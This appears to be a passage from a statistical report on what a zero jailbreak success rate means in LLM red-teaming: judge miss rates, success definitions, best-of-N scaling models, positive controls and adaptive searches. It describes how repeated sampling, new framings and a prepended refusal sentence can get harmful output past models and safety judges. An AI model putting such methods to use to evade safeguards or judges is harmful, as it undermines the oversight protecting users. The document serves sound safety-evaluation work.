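An average value of s can hide a category or framing in which the judge misses almost every success. Suppose a judge catches 10% of successes in fictional framings and 91.8% elsewhere. If a tenth of the successes used to validate it were fictional, its average recall would be 0.836, the same as the MLCommons ensemble. If only fictional framings succeeded in Category A, however, s would be 0.1 there, and the upper bound would be 1.5% instead of 0.18%. If one framing out of ten were fictional, the success rate within that framing could be as high as 15%.

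Nguyen and colleagues may have found a case in which a judge missed successful attacks. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests for each, and scored the results with three judges. These included a trained classifier and Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose model that graded responses for refusal, specificity and how convincing they were. For an attack that used a science-fiction framing, the classifier recorded no successes in 150 cases, while Qwen3-30B recorded 56. The classifier's zero would give an upper bound of 2.0% on the attack's success rate, far below the 37% rate from Qwen3-30B.

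If the graded judge was right, the classifier missed all 56 successes, so its recall for that framing was probably below about 5%. The same classifier recorded 94 successes in 150 cases for another attack, so it was not uniformly strict. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to settle which judge was right, and they note that the two may have used different definitions of success. Each request had only one response under this framing, so the judges are unlikely to have disagreed because they scored different responses.

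Changing the model behind a judge can also produce a zero. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) gave three models the same yes-or-no judging prompt. For an attack based on persuasion, the reported ASR was 0% with Qwen, 2% with Ministral and 64% with Gemma. Each figure comes from a separate run in which the judge also took part in the attack, so differences in the responses may explain some of the gap. However, the three models also differed on a fixed set of human-labelled responses. Qwen missed 74% of the responses that substantively fulfilled a harmful request, Ministral 82% and Gemma 30%.

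A tester should therefore estimate s separately for each category and framing, although this requires many labels. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) breaks down its judge's errors by harm domain and by target model, using 600 human-labelled responses, and calls the results preliminary. Only harmful responses count towards a miss rate, so each domain's estimate uses a fraction of the 600. To show with 95% confidence that s is at least 0.9 for one category, a tester needs 29 confirmed harmful responses, and the judge must catch all of them. Category A has none, so the tester would have to get them from another target.

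### What counts as a success

Even a judge that applies its definition of success perfectly can produce a misleading zero if readers assume a different definition. Evaluations may count a response as a success if it is not a refusal, if it violates a policy, or if it gives useful help with the harmful task.

Nguyen and colleagues show that the ASR of a single attack can range from near zero to almost 100% depending on the judge. The attack translates requests into languages for which models have little training data. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave an ASR of 96.0%. The classifier gave 62.7%, and the graded judge gave 2.7%, or four successes in 150 cases. For one of the models, they read the 50 responses selected for the classifier and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, so the target had neither refused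 nor helped.

If every response in a category is a genuine refusal, the target declined each time, regardless of what it knows about the subject. A keyword judge can't establish this, because it also counts a response that apologises and then complies as a refusal. If the judge counts policy violations, a zero depends on what the policy allows. The MLCommons standard, for example, permits background information, so a target could provide it and still score zero. If the judge counts only useful help, a target that tried to help every time but got the details wrong could also score zero. A more capable model with the same safeguards might then give useful help.

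The appropriate definition also depends on the type of harm. The target causes harm simply by writing hateful rhetoric or defamatory claims, whereas its help with a weapon is dangerous only if it works. Maple and colleagues allow for this difference by giving complete, reusable hateful or defamatory material the top score for practical help, even if it contains no instructions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* instead tells its annotators to ignore accuracy, so malicious code that would not run still counts as harmful. Under that rule, a zero for weapons depends more on the target's willingness to help and less on its knowledge.

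Stricter judging also leaves more requests with no recorded success. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) scored the same responses with two judges, one of which labeled 4.4% of them unsafe and the other 0.3%. For one target, two prompts had no successes according to the stricter judge. That number rose to 23 for the same responses when a success required both judges to label a response unsafe.

### Flat refusals and near misses

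A yes-or-no verdict treats a flat refusal and a nearly complete answer as the same failure. In 2024, Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a benchmark with a graded judge, to deal with the opposite problem. As Gao recounts, they showed that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates were "empty", because the target stopped refusing but said little of use. Their judge first decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. Any other response scores

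(specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

The score runs from 0 to 1. Davis et al. and Nguyen et al. both count a response as a success if it scores above 0.5. Davis et al. had to choose this threshold because the original rubric has none. A response rated 3 for both qualities scores exactly 0.5 and counts as a failure. If every response in a category scored 0.5, the ASR would be zero, as it would be if every response were a flat refusal, but the mean score would be 0.5 instead of 0.

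The two MLCommons scales, for acceptance of the harmful act (*legitimization*) and practical help (*enablement*), also separate partial answers from refusals. A neutral description of the act scores 1 for legitimization, while carrying out the request as a routine task scores 2. Background or common knowledge scores 1 for enablement. A response that condemns an act and then explains how to do it scores 0 for legitimization but 2 for enablement, so it is still a violation. Category A could have either of these distributions:

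| Category A | Both scores 0 | Highest score 1 | Highest score 2 | ASR per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusals | 1,980 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Near misses | 1,300 | 700 | 0 | 0% |

The upper bound is the same for both, but the near misses are more concerning. In 700 attempts the target engaged with the task to some extent, and a better framing might elicit more. The judge also had 700 chances to mistake a 2 for a 1, compared with 20 among the flat refusals.

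Graded scores also contain errors. When nine reviewers scored the same 40 responses for MLCommons, their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. Davis and colleagues found that small models using the StrongREJECT rubric gave refusals an average score of about 0.3, which would make flat refusals look like near misses. *JailMeter* found that the rubric can also miss real successes, with a recall of only 25.7% in its tests, and attributes this to abstract criteria that make the judge too conservative.

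Responses that combine a refusal with real help are especially easy to miss. Gao took harmful responses that the judges had correctly flagged and added only a one-sentence refusal to the start of each. The three general-purpose models reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier reversed 0.4%. Under the StrongREJECT formula, a response scores 0 if the judge mistakes it for a refusal, so it would not even show up as a near miss.

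### Reading the failed attempts

The most direct way to check a zero is to have people read a random sample of the attempts that the judge marked as failures. Published audits don't always do this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels, but only for responses that an automated judge had flagged, because reading the rest would have cost too much. That audit can reveal the judge's false alarms but not its misses. The judge flagged nothing in Category A, so the same procedure would select no responses for human review.

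The number of responses to read depends on how many missed successes the tester wants to be able to detect. If 20 of the 2,000 responses are missed successes, reading 277 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Missed successes among 2,000 | Share | Responses to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5% | 115 |
| 20 | 1% | 277 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 517 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1,054 |
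| 1 | 0.05% | 1,900 |

These numbers hold even if the missed successes cluster in a few requests, because the reviewers sample from a fixed set of responses. Reading 115 responses is enough to detect a judge as poor as the one with s = 0.059, if the true rate is near the 2.5% bound for that judge. Confirming the 0.18% bound by reading alone would require reading more than half of the set. If reviewers read 277 responses and find nothing harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1% on the true rate. This is weaker than 0.18%, but it doesn't require a value for s.

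Reviewers can focus more on the responses where the judge is most likely to have missed a success. In the pool that *Jev-as-a-Reward* sampled, 94.5% of responses were refusals and 5.5% were substantive answers. With the same proportions, Category A would have 1,890 refusals and 110 substantive answers, and a random sample of 277 would include only about 15 of the substantive answers. Reading all 110 and a random 150 of the refusals is slightly less work and finds every missed success among the substantive answers, but it leaves more uncertainty about the refusals. If those 150 contain nothing harmful, up to 35 missed successes could remain among the other refusals, compared with 19 in the whole set after a clean random sample of 277.

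Reviewers make mistakes too. Gao had two annotators label 80 harmful responses that the judges had passed because of altered wording. The annotators disagreed on five, and in two of those cases the opening refusal had misled one annotator as well. To measure how much reviewers miss, a tester can mix known harmful responses into the sample, as Gao did in a calibration round. If reviewers catch 90% of them, the tester needs about 310 responses, instead of the 277, to detect 20 missed successes.

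## How risk grows with repeated attempts

An attacker with an automated script can send the same request thousands of times and needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability θ, independently of the others, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. The chance that the request *breaks*, meaning that at least one attempt succeeds, is therefore

1 − (1 − θ)^N

ASR@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts at a request succeeds, averaged over all requests. When θ, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small, the chance of at least one success starts out close to N × θ, so ten times as many attempts make a success about ten times as likely. The growth slows only once a success is fairly likely.

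If θ were 1 in 10,000 for every request in Category A, the category's 2,000 attempts would still produce no successes 82% of the time. But an attacker who made 10,000 attempts on each request would succeed on about 25 of the 40 requests, or 63%.

### A hundred repeats of an unchanged request

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, without any framing, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older open-weight model from Meta. With one response per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. They then collected 100 responses to each request, keeping the wording unchanged and the model's randomness at the default setting of Ollama, a program for running models locally. The ASR per request rose to 100% with keyword matching, 80% with the trained classifier and 50% with the graded judge. In an informal manual review, it was about 42%.

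Zero successes was the most likely result of the earlier test, even if the 42% figure is right. If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, θ, an ASR@100 of 42% would imply a θ of about 0.54%. At that rate, there is a 76% chance that 50 single attempts would all fail.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may provide "probabilistic suppression", which makes harmful responses rare without ruling them out. But they also doubt this reading, because more sampling produces more incoherent text, some of which the judge may count as harmful. They found incoherent responses that contained words from the request. If the graded judge scored all 100 responses, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% per response would be enough to produce its 50% attack success rate. The manual review makes false alarms a less likely explanation, but its criteria were subjective, and nobody had validated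 the graded judge for this task. They therefore call suppression a hypothesis for further study. They add that the result does not show that every request has a failure probability above zero. By the manual count, more than half of the requests had produced no harmful response after 100 attempts.

### The same average, three different curves

ASR@N depends on both the average θ and how θ varies between requests. In each of the three hypothetical cases below, the average θ is 1 in 10,000, and Category A's 2,000 attempts would produce no successes about 82% of the time.

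| How θ varies between requests | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | ASR@100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 for every request | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Spread out, with many requests far below the average | 8.5% | 39% | 73% |
| 0.4% for one request in 40, exactly zero for the rest | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the third case, the attacker breaks the one weak request within about a thousand attempts and gains nothing from further attempts. For a given average success rate, ASR@N is highest when every request has the same rate, because repeated successes on one request don't break any others. The tester's result of zero successes is equally consistent with all three cases, even though their ASR@N at 100,000 attempts ranges from 2.5% to nearly 100%.

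Differences in spread can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that makes random changes to a request's text with one that uses a specially trained model. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes had the lower ASR@1 but the higher success rate by the 15th attempt. According to one of the two judges, they had succeeded on 93% of the requests after 1,000 attempts, compared with 75% for the trained model.

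The success rate can also vary between framings of a single request, so trying new framings usually raises the risk more than repeating one does. Suppose one framing in ten succeeds 10% of the time and the others never do. Ten attempts with one randomly chosen framing have a 6.5% chance of at least one success, while ten attempts that each use a new random framing have a 9.6% chance. *Escaping Alignment* proves the general result that, for the same number of attempts, repeating one random variation of a request never does better on average than trying a new variation each time.

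### The Beta model

Hughes and colleagues introduced the random-changes attack in 2024 under the name "Best-of-N jailbreaking". As Feng and colleagues recount, its success rate followed a power law as the number of attempts (N) grew. However, the steepness of the curve differed between combinations of attack, target and judge, and nobody could predict it.

Feng and colleagues derive the curve from the way θ varies between requests. They assume that θ follows a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), with a density proportional to

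θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

Earlier, a beta distribution described a tester's uncertainty about a single rate. Here it describes real differences between requests. A small α puts many requests near zero, and a small β puts many near 100%. Averaging (1 − θ)^N over this distribution gives the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts:

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ C × N^(−α)

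Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C is the constant Γ(α + β)/Γ(β). The approximation holds for large N. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are mainly those with θ below about 1/N. Under a beta distribution, the share of such requests shrinks in proportion to N^(−α).

With α = 0.4, every tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of unbroken requests by 60%. If 60% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, 24% will be unbroken after 1,000 and 9.5% after 10,000. A smaller α means that risk grows more slowly. One passage in the paper mistakenly reverses this relationship, contradicting the formula.

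To make a forecast, the tester makes n attempts on each request and finds the values of α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The version of the method that Feng and colleagues found most accurate then starts from the measured ASR@n:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

They tested it on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two targets and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast ASR@1,000 for each of the twelve combinations and compared it with the measured value. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. It does badly because it assumes that a request with no successes in the first 100 attempts will never have one.

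The bootstrap has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 requests with 100 attempts each and a θ of 1% for every request, which gives a true ASR@100 of 63.4%. Their nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained that value in only 4% of simulations. Resampling can't add a success to a request that has none, though it can remove a request's only success.

The test of the Beta model has limits that matter for Category A. The measured ASR@1,000 was at least 72% in every combination, so all of the attacks eventually worked on most requests. The forecasts also went no further than ten times the number of attempts in the data. Using 40 requests, as in Category A, instead of 159 raised the average error to 2.9 points, which is still small. But a forecast based on ASR@n requires a stable value, and Zhang and colleagues found that ASR@100 is unstable when successes are rare. When they repeated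 one of their experiments with a new random seed and on different hardware, the success rate per attempt barely changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the number of broken requests fell from 15 to 8 out of 100.

### The Beta model without any successes

When no attempts succeed, the Beta model has no best fit. Under this model, the probability of Category A's result is the unbroken share after 50 attempts, raised to the power of 40. This probability is below 100% for every possible α and β, but it gets closer to 100% as the distribution moves towards zero, so any fit can be improved. With α = 0.4 and β = 4,000, the second case in the table above, it is 82%. With β = 40,000 it is 98%, and with β = 400,000 it is 99.8%. Over the same three cases, the forecast for ASR@10,000 falls from 39% to 8.5% to 1.0%. In the limit, the model simply extends the observed zero to every N.

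The shortcut that starts from ASR@n is no more reliable. It uses only α, which the data no longer determine, because any α fits equally well if β is allowed to grow. The shortcut would forecast an ASR@10,000 of 88% if the fitting software happened to stop at α = 0.4, but close to zero if it stopped near α = 0.

The zero does still set an upper bound on ASR@N. If the 40 requests are a random sample, and the attacker uses the same framings in the same proportions, the 95% upper bound for N of 50 or more is

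1 − 0.05^(N/2,000)

This bound holds for any spread of θ, and the worst case is when all the rates are equal. A tester could get a smaller bound by assuming a particular shape for the spread. For example, Feng and colleagues report that common attacks often have an α below 1 and a β below 2.

| N | Upper bound on ASR@N, any spread | Upper bound, beta distribution with β of at most 2 |
|---|---|---|
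| 50 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 200 | 26% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 13% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

At N = 50 the two columns agree, because the tester made 50 attempts per request. Beyond that, the low figures in the right-hand column come from the assumption about β. Feng and colleagues based their range on attacks that break most requests, and attacks on Category A may behave very differently. The left-hand column shows that 2,000 failed attempts are compatible with the attacker breaking almost every request within 10,000 attempts each.

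### Adding requests that never break

A beta distribution gives every request a θ above zero, however small. To allow for a structural zero, Zhang and colleagues added a *point mass*, so that a share of requests, p₀, has a θ of exactly zero and the θ values of the rest follow a beta distribution. ASR@N then levels off at 1 − p₀ as attempts increase.

They fitted this model to their results for three open-weight targets protected by the same defense, with 100 requests and 100 attempts per request. As a first check, they compared the fitted ASR@100 with the measured values.

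| Target | Measured ASR@100 | Fitted ASR@100 | Forecast ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.0% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.0% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The model's predictions were too low even for the data it was fitted to. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were lower than the results already measured at 100, although a request that has been broken once still counts as broken after more attempts. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions beyond 100 attempts. They attribute the problem to the model's single beta distribution, which could not describe both the requests that broke on nearly every attempt and the many others that broke only rarely.

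The failure is weak evidence about whether some requests have a θ of zero. Zhang and colleagues estimated the parameters by matching averages and variances, while Feng and colleagues chose the values that made the data most likely, so a different fitting method might have done better. For Category A, the point-mass model with p₀ = 100% would fit perfectly, but so would a model with no point mass and a tiny θ for every request.

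### The barrier model

*Escaping Alignment* replaces the beta distribution with a model from physics in which a particle has to cross an energy barrier by random thermal motion. Each request has a barrier E = −ln θ, so a θ of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a barrier of 9.2. Barriers are normally distributed across requests, so θ is log-normal. Three more parameters help describe how θ varies between versions of the same request and how it changes with the model's randomness setting.

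The two models differ most for the hardest requests. The log-normal distribution has fewer requests with an extremely small θ, so the unbroken share eventually falls faster than any power law. On a power law, the exponent stays the same at every N. In the barrier model, it keeps rising. The paper reports measured exponents for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the stricter of two judges, alongside the values from a barrier model fitted to at most 100 variations of each request:

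| N | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured exponent | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Barrier model | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

A rising exponent alone could still fit the Beta model, because the model's exact curve also steepens until N is well above β. But with β below 2, as Feng and colleagues report, the steepening would end within a few dozen attempts, whereas here it continues into the thousands.

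The paper also compares forecasts for up to 10,000 variations of each of 400 requests, again using models fitted to at most 100 variations. The barrier model's estimate of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23, depending on the target and the judge, while the Beta model's was off by a factor of 1.25 to 1.94. Feng and colleagues' own results also suggest that the Beta model tends to understate the long-run risk. Nine of their twelve forecasts were below the measured ASR@1,000 and only two were above it, as one would expect if the true exponent rises and the model holds it constant.

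The paper fits the barrier model to five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but it tests forecasts for up to 10,000 variations on only two of them, both from the Qwen family. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which an outside attacker can't do. The forecasts were also based on 300 responses for each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per request, which is far more data than Feng and colleagues used in their test.

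### Requests that stay unbroken

Up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded in 10,000 variations. The barrier model treats them as *censored* observations. The tester knows only that the barrier is probably higher than some level, much as a medical study gives only a minimum survival time for patients who are still alive when it ends. Dropping such requests makes a target look weaker than it is. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out the requests with too few successes to fit individually raises the typical θ from about 6% to 13%. The Beta model in Feng and colleagues' method also keeps requests with no successes in its likelihood, so the two models differ more in the shape of the distribution than in how they handle a zero.

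When most requests stay unbroken, the models fit the data about equally well. In a test on 200 HarmBench requests, 86 never broke in 1,950 variations according to the stricter judge, and 135 never broke when both judges had to agree on a break. The barrier model, the Beta model and a simple power law all forecast the unbroken share to within about 10%, because the curve was so flat that almost any model would fit it. Category A is the extreme case, with all 40 requests unbroken. The barrier model has no best fit there, because raising every barrier always makes the observed zero more likely.

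At the other extreme, a small set of requests can distort the curve once nearly all of them have broken. The last unbroken request then determines the result, and its chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with N. Halder and colleagues reported this exponential phase in 2026 and took it for a general law. *Escaping Alignment* attributes it to the limited number of requests, because the phase began at a higher N when the test set was larger.

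### False alarms at large N

As the number of attempts grows, false alarms can make unbroken requests look broken. In *Escaping Alignment*, the more lenient of two judges counted all 400 requests as broken within 10,000 variations for the smaller Qwen model. A human audit found that only 14% of the responses this judge flagged were harmful. For the 20 hardest requests, the audit covered 97 responses that only the lenient judge had flagged, and two were harmful. The judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the responses to those requests, so it was almost certain to report a success on any one of them within a few hundred attempts. When a success required both judges to agree, 39 requests stayed unbroken.

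Some of those 39 may not be real zeros, because judges also miss successful attacks. Of the 96 audited responses that both judges had passed, three were harmful.

A language model used as a judge may also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured the effect on a set of ten requests by requiring a judge to return ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. With the judge's randomness turned off, the stricter rule made no difference. Random verdicts can raise ASR@N because it requires only one harmful verdict in N attempts. Feng and colleagues define θ as the chance that the whole process of attack, response and verdict ends in a recorded success, so their curves include any errors the judge makes.

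### Why failures cannot establish a rate of zero

No number of failed attempts can show that θ is exactly zero rather than very small. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − θ)^n, which is at least 1 − n × θ. If θ is 1/(100 × n), all n attempts will therefore fail at least 99% of the time. For Category A's 2,000 attempts, this θ is 1 in 200,000. Making more attempts reduces the largest θ that is likely to go undetected, but never to zero. A single genuine success is enough to show that θ is above zero.

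A model with a point mass has the same problem. Suppose the tester replaces its θ of zero with 1 in a billion. Even after 10,000 attempts on each of 40 requests, the probability of seeing no successes falls by only 0.04 percentage points. The tester therefore has to choose between the two versions using something other than the counts, such as knowledge of how the target produces its refusals.

For an attacker with a limited budget, the difference between a θ of zero and a very small θ hardly matters. If θ is 1 in a billion, 10,000 attempts on a request have a 0.001% chance of at least one success. A tester can therefore use finite data to put an upper bound on ASR@N for a stated N. But bringing the upper bound on ASR@10,000 down to 5%, with no assumption about the spread of θ, takes about 584,000 failed attempts, with at most 10,000 on each request.

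Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, reduce the testing required by working with probabilities instead of counts. They estimate how likely each query in a sample is to produce a harmful behavior, and they find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. They use this trend to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. As in the search by Nazeri and colleagues, access to the model's token probabilities makes it possible to estimate the probability of outputs that never appear in a sample, so a category with no successes can still provide data for a forecast. But the forecast only covers more queries of the same kind, and an attacker may try a different kind after repeated refusals.

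## Whether the search could have found a weakness

Repeating Category A's ten framings more times would lower the upper bound on their success rate, but it could not reveal an eleventh framing that succeeds against the target. To interpret the zero, the tester also needs to know how likely the search was to find a weakness if one existed.

### The probability that a weakness remains

The probability of harm is rarely exactly zero, so "weakness" needs a threshold. Suppose it means a framing that an attacker could use and that gets harmful help on at least one attempt in a hundred. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the category has such a weakness. Let d be the *detection probability*, the chance that the search records a success if the weakness exists.

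A zero can then come about in two ways. Either the weakness exists and the search misses it, which has probability q(1 − d), or there is no weakness, which has probability 1 − q. After a zero, the probability that a weakness exists is

q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

| Detection probability d | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.2% | 44% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 33% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 9.1% | 66% |
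| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 16% |

If a search has probability d of detecting a weakness that exists, finding no successful attacks multiplies the odds of a weakness by 1 − d. The odds fall to a tenth of their previous value when d is 0.9, but only to four fifths when d is 0.2. The judge counts as part of the search, because a weakness goes undetected if the judge misses the attack that succeeded.

More repeats raise d only up to a point. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Category A's weakness, if it has one, lies in one of the ten framings. The tester tried each framing 200 times, so a framing that works 1% of the time would have had an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. That gives d = 0.5 × 0.87, or 0.43, and finding no successes lowers the probability of a weakness from q = 50% to 36%. Doubling the repeats would lower it to 34%, and unlimited repeats to 33%. If the tester instead uses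 the extra 2,000 attempts on ten new framings, and these raise the chance of covering the weakness from 50% to 80%, the probability falls to 23%.

The choice of q matters as much as d, and past results suggest that q is high. A *universal jailbreak* is an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute's testers had found one in every system they had tested. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours and broke every model. These results don't give a value of q for any particular harm category, since a universal jailbreak need not work in all of them. But if q is 95%, d must be above 0.99 to bring the probability of a weakness below 10%.

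### Positive controls

The tester can't estimate d from Category A's own results, but can test the search on a *positive control*, a target or category with a known weakness. The tester runs the same search with the same budget and judge, and checks whether it finds the weakness. The control could be an older version of the target, a copy that the tester has deliberately weakened, or a harm category where attacks have succeeded before.

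One successful control is weak evidence. If the search succeeds on all k controls, the 95% lower bound on d is 0.05^(1/k). Under a uniform prior, the average value of d is (k + 1)/(k + 2). The last two columns show the formula's result for each of these values of d, with q at 50%.

| Controls, all successful | Lower bound on d | Average d | Weakness remains (lower bound) | Weakness remains (average) |
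|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 67% | 49% | 25% |
| 5 | 55% | 86% | 31% | 12% |
| 10 | 74% | 92% | 21% | 7.7% |
| 29 | 90% | 97% | 8.9% | 3.1% |

The formula calls for the average, but with few controls the average comes mostly from the prior. The lower bound shows how little the controls themselves have established. Both columns assume that the controls are independent, but ten copies of a model that the tester weakened in the same way are closer to one control than to ten.

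Controls can also expose faults in the attack software. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that mishandling invisible whitespace characters cut one attack's success rate by 28%. Such faults raise no obvious error and only make the target look safer than it is. Even reasonable setups of the same attack, all using a system prompt, gave success rates between 71% and 85% on one model. Testers can partly guard against these problems by first reproducing a published result on a known target.

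*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a comparison of four frontier models that contained positive controls of this kind. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, across five high-risk domains. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

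| Target | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The attacks succeeded hundreds of times on Grok and Gemini, so a faulty search is unlikely to explain the two zeros. The random attacks show with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of attacks assembled this way are universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, compared with an observed 1.8% for Gemini and 6.3% for Grok. The expert-guided attacks do not support a similar bound because they were not a random sample.

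If $14,200 is the cost of the whole unsuccessful search, and successes arrive at a constant rate per dollar, the rule of three gives a 95% lower bound on the average cost of a successful attack of a third of that sum, or about $4,700.

The search was also large enough to find jailbreaks in its weaker controls. A tester who ran only 100 of the 1,000 random attacks would have missed all 18 of Gemini's universal jailbreaks about 15% of the time.

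FAR.AI says that a model with no universal jailbreaks in this test "has not been certified secure", because the test left out more complex attacks that change in response to the target. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Unless the safeguards changed between the two tests, the model had a weakness that this search could not find, even though the search passed both of its controls.

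### When a control misleads

A control gives an accurate estimate of d only if its weakness is about as hard to find as the one the tester is worried about. The control's weakness is usually easier to find, since someone has already found it.

Testing the search on an older version of the target is especially likely to make it look more effective than it is. Developers train new versions against known jailbreaks, so a list of known jailbreaks will work well on the old version and badly on the new one. The tester would get a high d from framings that the developer has since trained against.

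A deliberately weakened model can be too easy a test. The UK AI Security Institute notes that simple techniques can cheaply remove the refusal training from a model whose weights are available. The resulting model answers plain requests, so almost any search will succeed on it. That success checks the judge and the software but doesn't test whether the search can find a framing that works. A better control would be a model with a narrow weakness, such as a copy of the evaluated model trained to comply under a single framing that the people running the search don't know about.

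Using another harm category as the control assumes that the target defends both equally well. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed 5 hours to break safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. If experts find a weakness at a constant rate, taking T hours on average, the chance that they find it within t hours is

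d = 1 − e^(−t/T)

A one-hour search would then succeed 99.8% of the time on the easier content and 18% of the time on biological misuse. A tester who used the easier category as a control would conclude that an hour was more than enough. The constant rate is a simplification, and each of the two times may rest on very few tests, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

An automated search can succeed on several control targets and still miss a weakness in the model being tested. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran eleven published attacks on five targets, using 200 requests from HarmBench. One automated search succeeded on 96%, 98%, 72.5% and 63% of requests on four of the targets. On the fifth, one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, it made 100 attempts on every request and never succeeded. If those 20,000 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success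 rate per attempt would be 0.015%. But a different automated search succeeded on 97% of the same requests on the same model, with an average of only seven attempts.

If the other four targets served as positive controls, the average d would be 83%, which would lower a prior of 50% to 14%. The model did have weaknesses, and they were not rare. The same judge scored both searches, so the zero can't be due to a judge that flags nothing.

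### Fixed lists and adaptive searches

What a zero supports depends on how the tester chose the attempts.

| Search | What a zero supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of framings | The target resists the framings on the list | All other framings, including small changes to those on the list |
| Automated search without feedback | Few of the variations that the program generates succeed | Variations that the program cannot generate |
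| Adaptive search | This search found no way through within its budget | A more capable attacker, a larger budget or a different starting point |
| Expert testers | People with these skills and this access found nothing in the time they spent | Other people, more time and automated searches |

A fixed list of attacks takes few resources to run, and testers can reuse it unchanged on every new model, so it is good for spotting safeguards that have got worse. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks often succeeded against defences where fixed attacks had near-zero success rates.

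An *adaptive search* uses the target's earlier responses to choose the next attempt. This can raise d considerably, because a partial answer indicates which direction is promising. But an adaptive search isn't necessarily a strong one. In tests by He and colleagues, a set of eight fixed templates succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests, a higher average than six of the seven attacks in which a language model wrote the prompts. Best-of-N jailbreaking, the random-changes attack, averaged 81.3%.

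Feedback also helps a search only if the responses differ. One adaptive attack succeeded on about 90% of requests against two Llama models but on only 38.5% and 16% against the two gpt-oss models. He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss models' very uniform refusals gave the attack little useful feedback. The same could happen in Category A if its 2,000 responses were nearly all flat refusals. An adaptive search would then amount to guessing, and its zero would deserve little more weight than a zero from a search without feedback.

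The search's budget also affects whether it finds a weakness. He and colleagues compare attacks at the same number of *target calls*, counting each response from the target as one call and tracking calls to the attacker's own model separately. They chose target calls because every attack has to make them, anyone can count them, and providers limit them. On one Llama model, an attack that used a language model to branch out from promising prompts succeeded more often than the random-changes attack after five calls per request (60.5% against 43.5%). After 100 calls, the random-changes attack succeeded more often (96% against 91.5%). A positive control with 100 calls per request therefore can't be used to estimate d for a search that stops after five.

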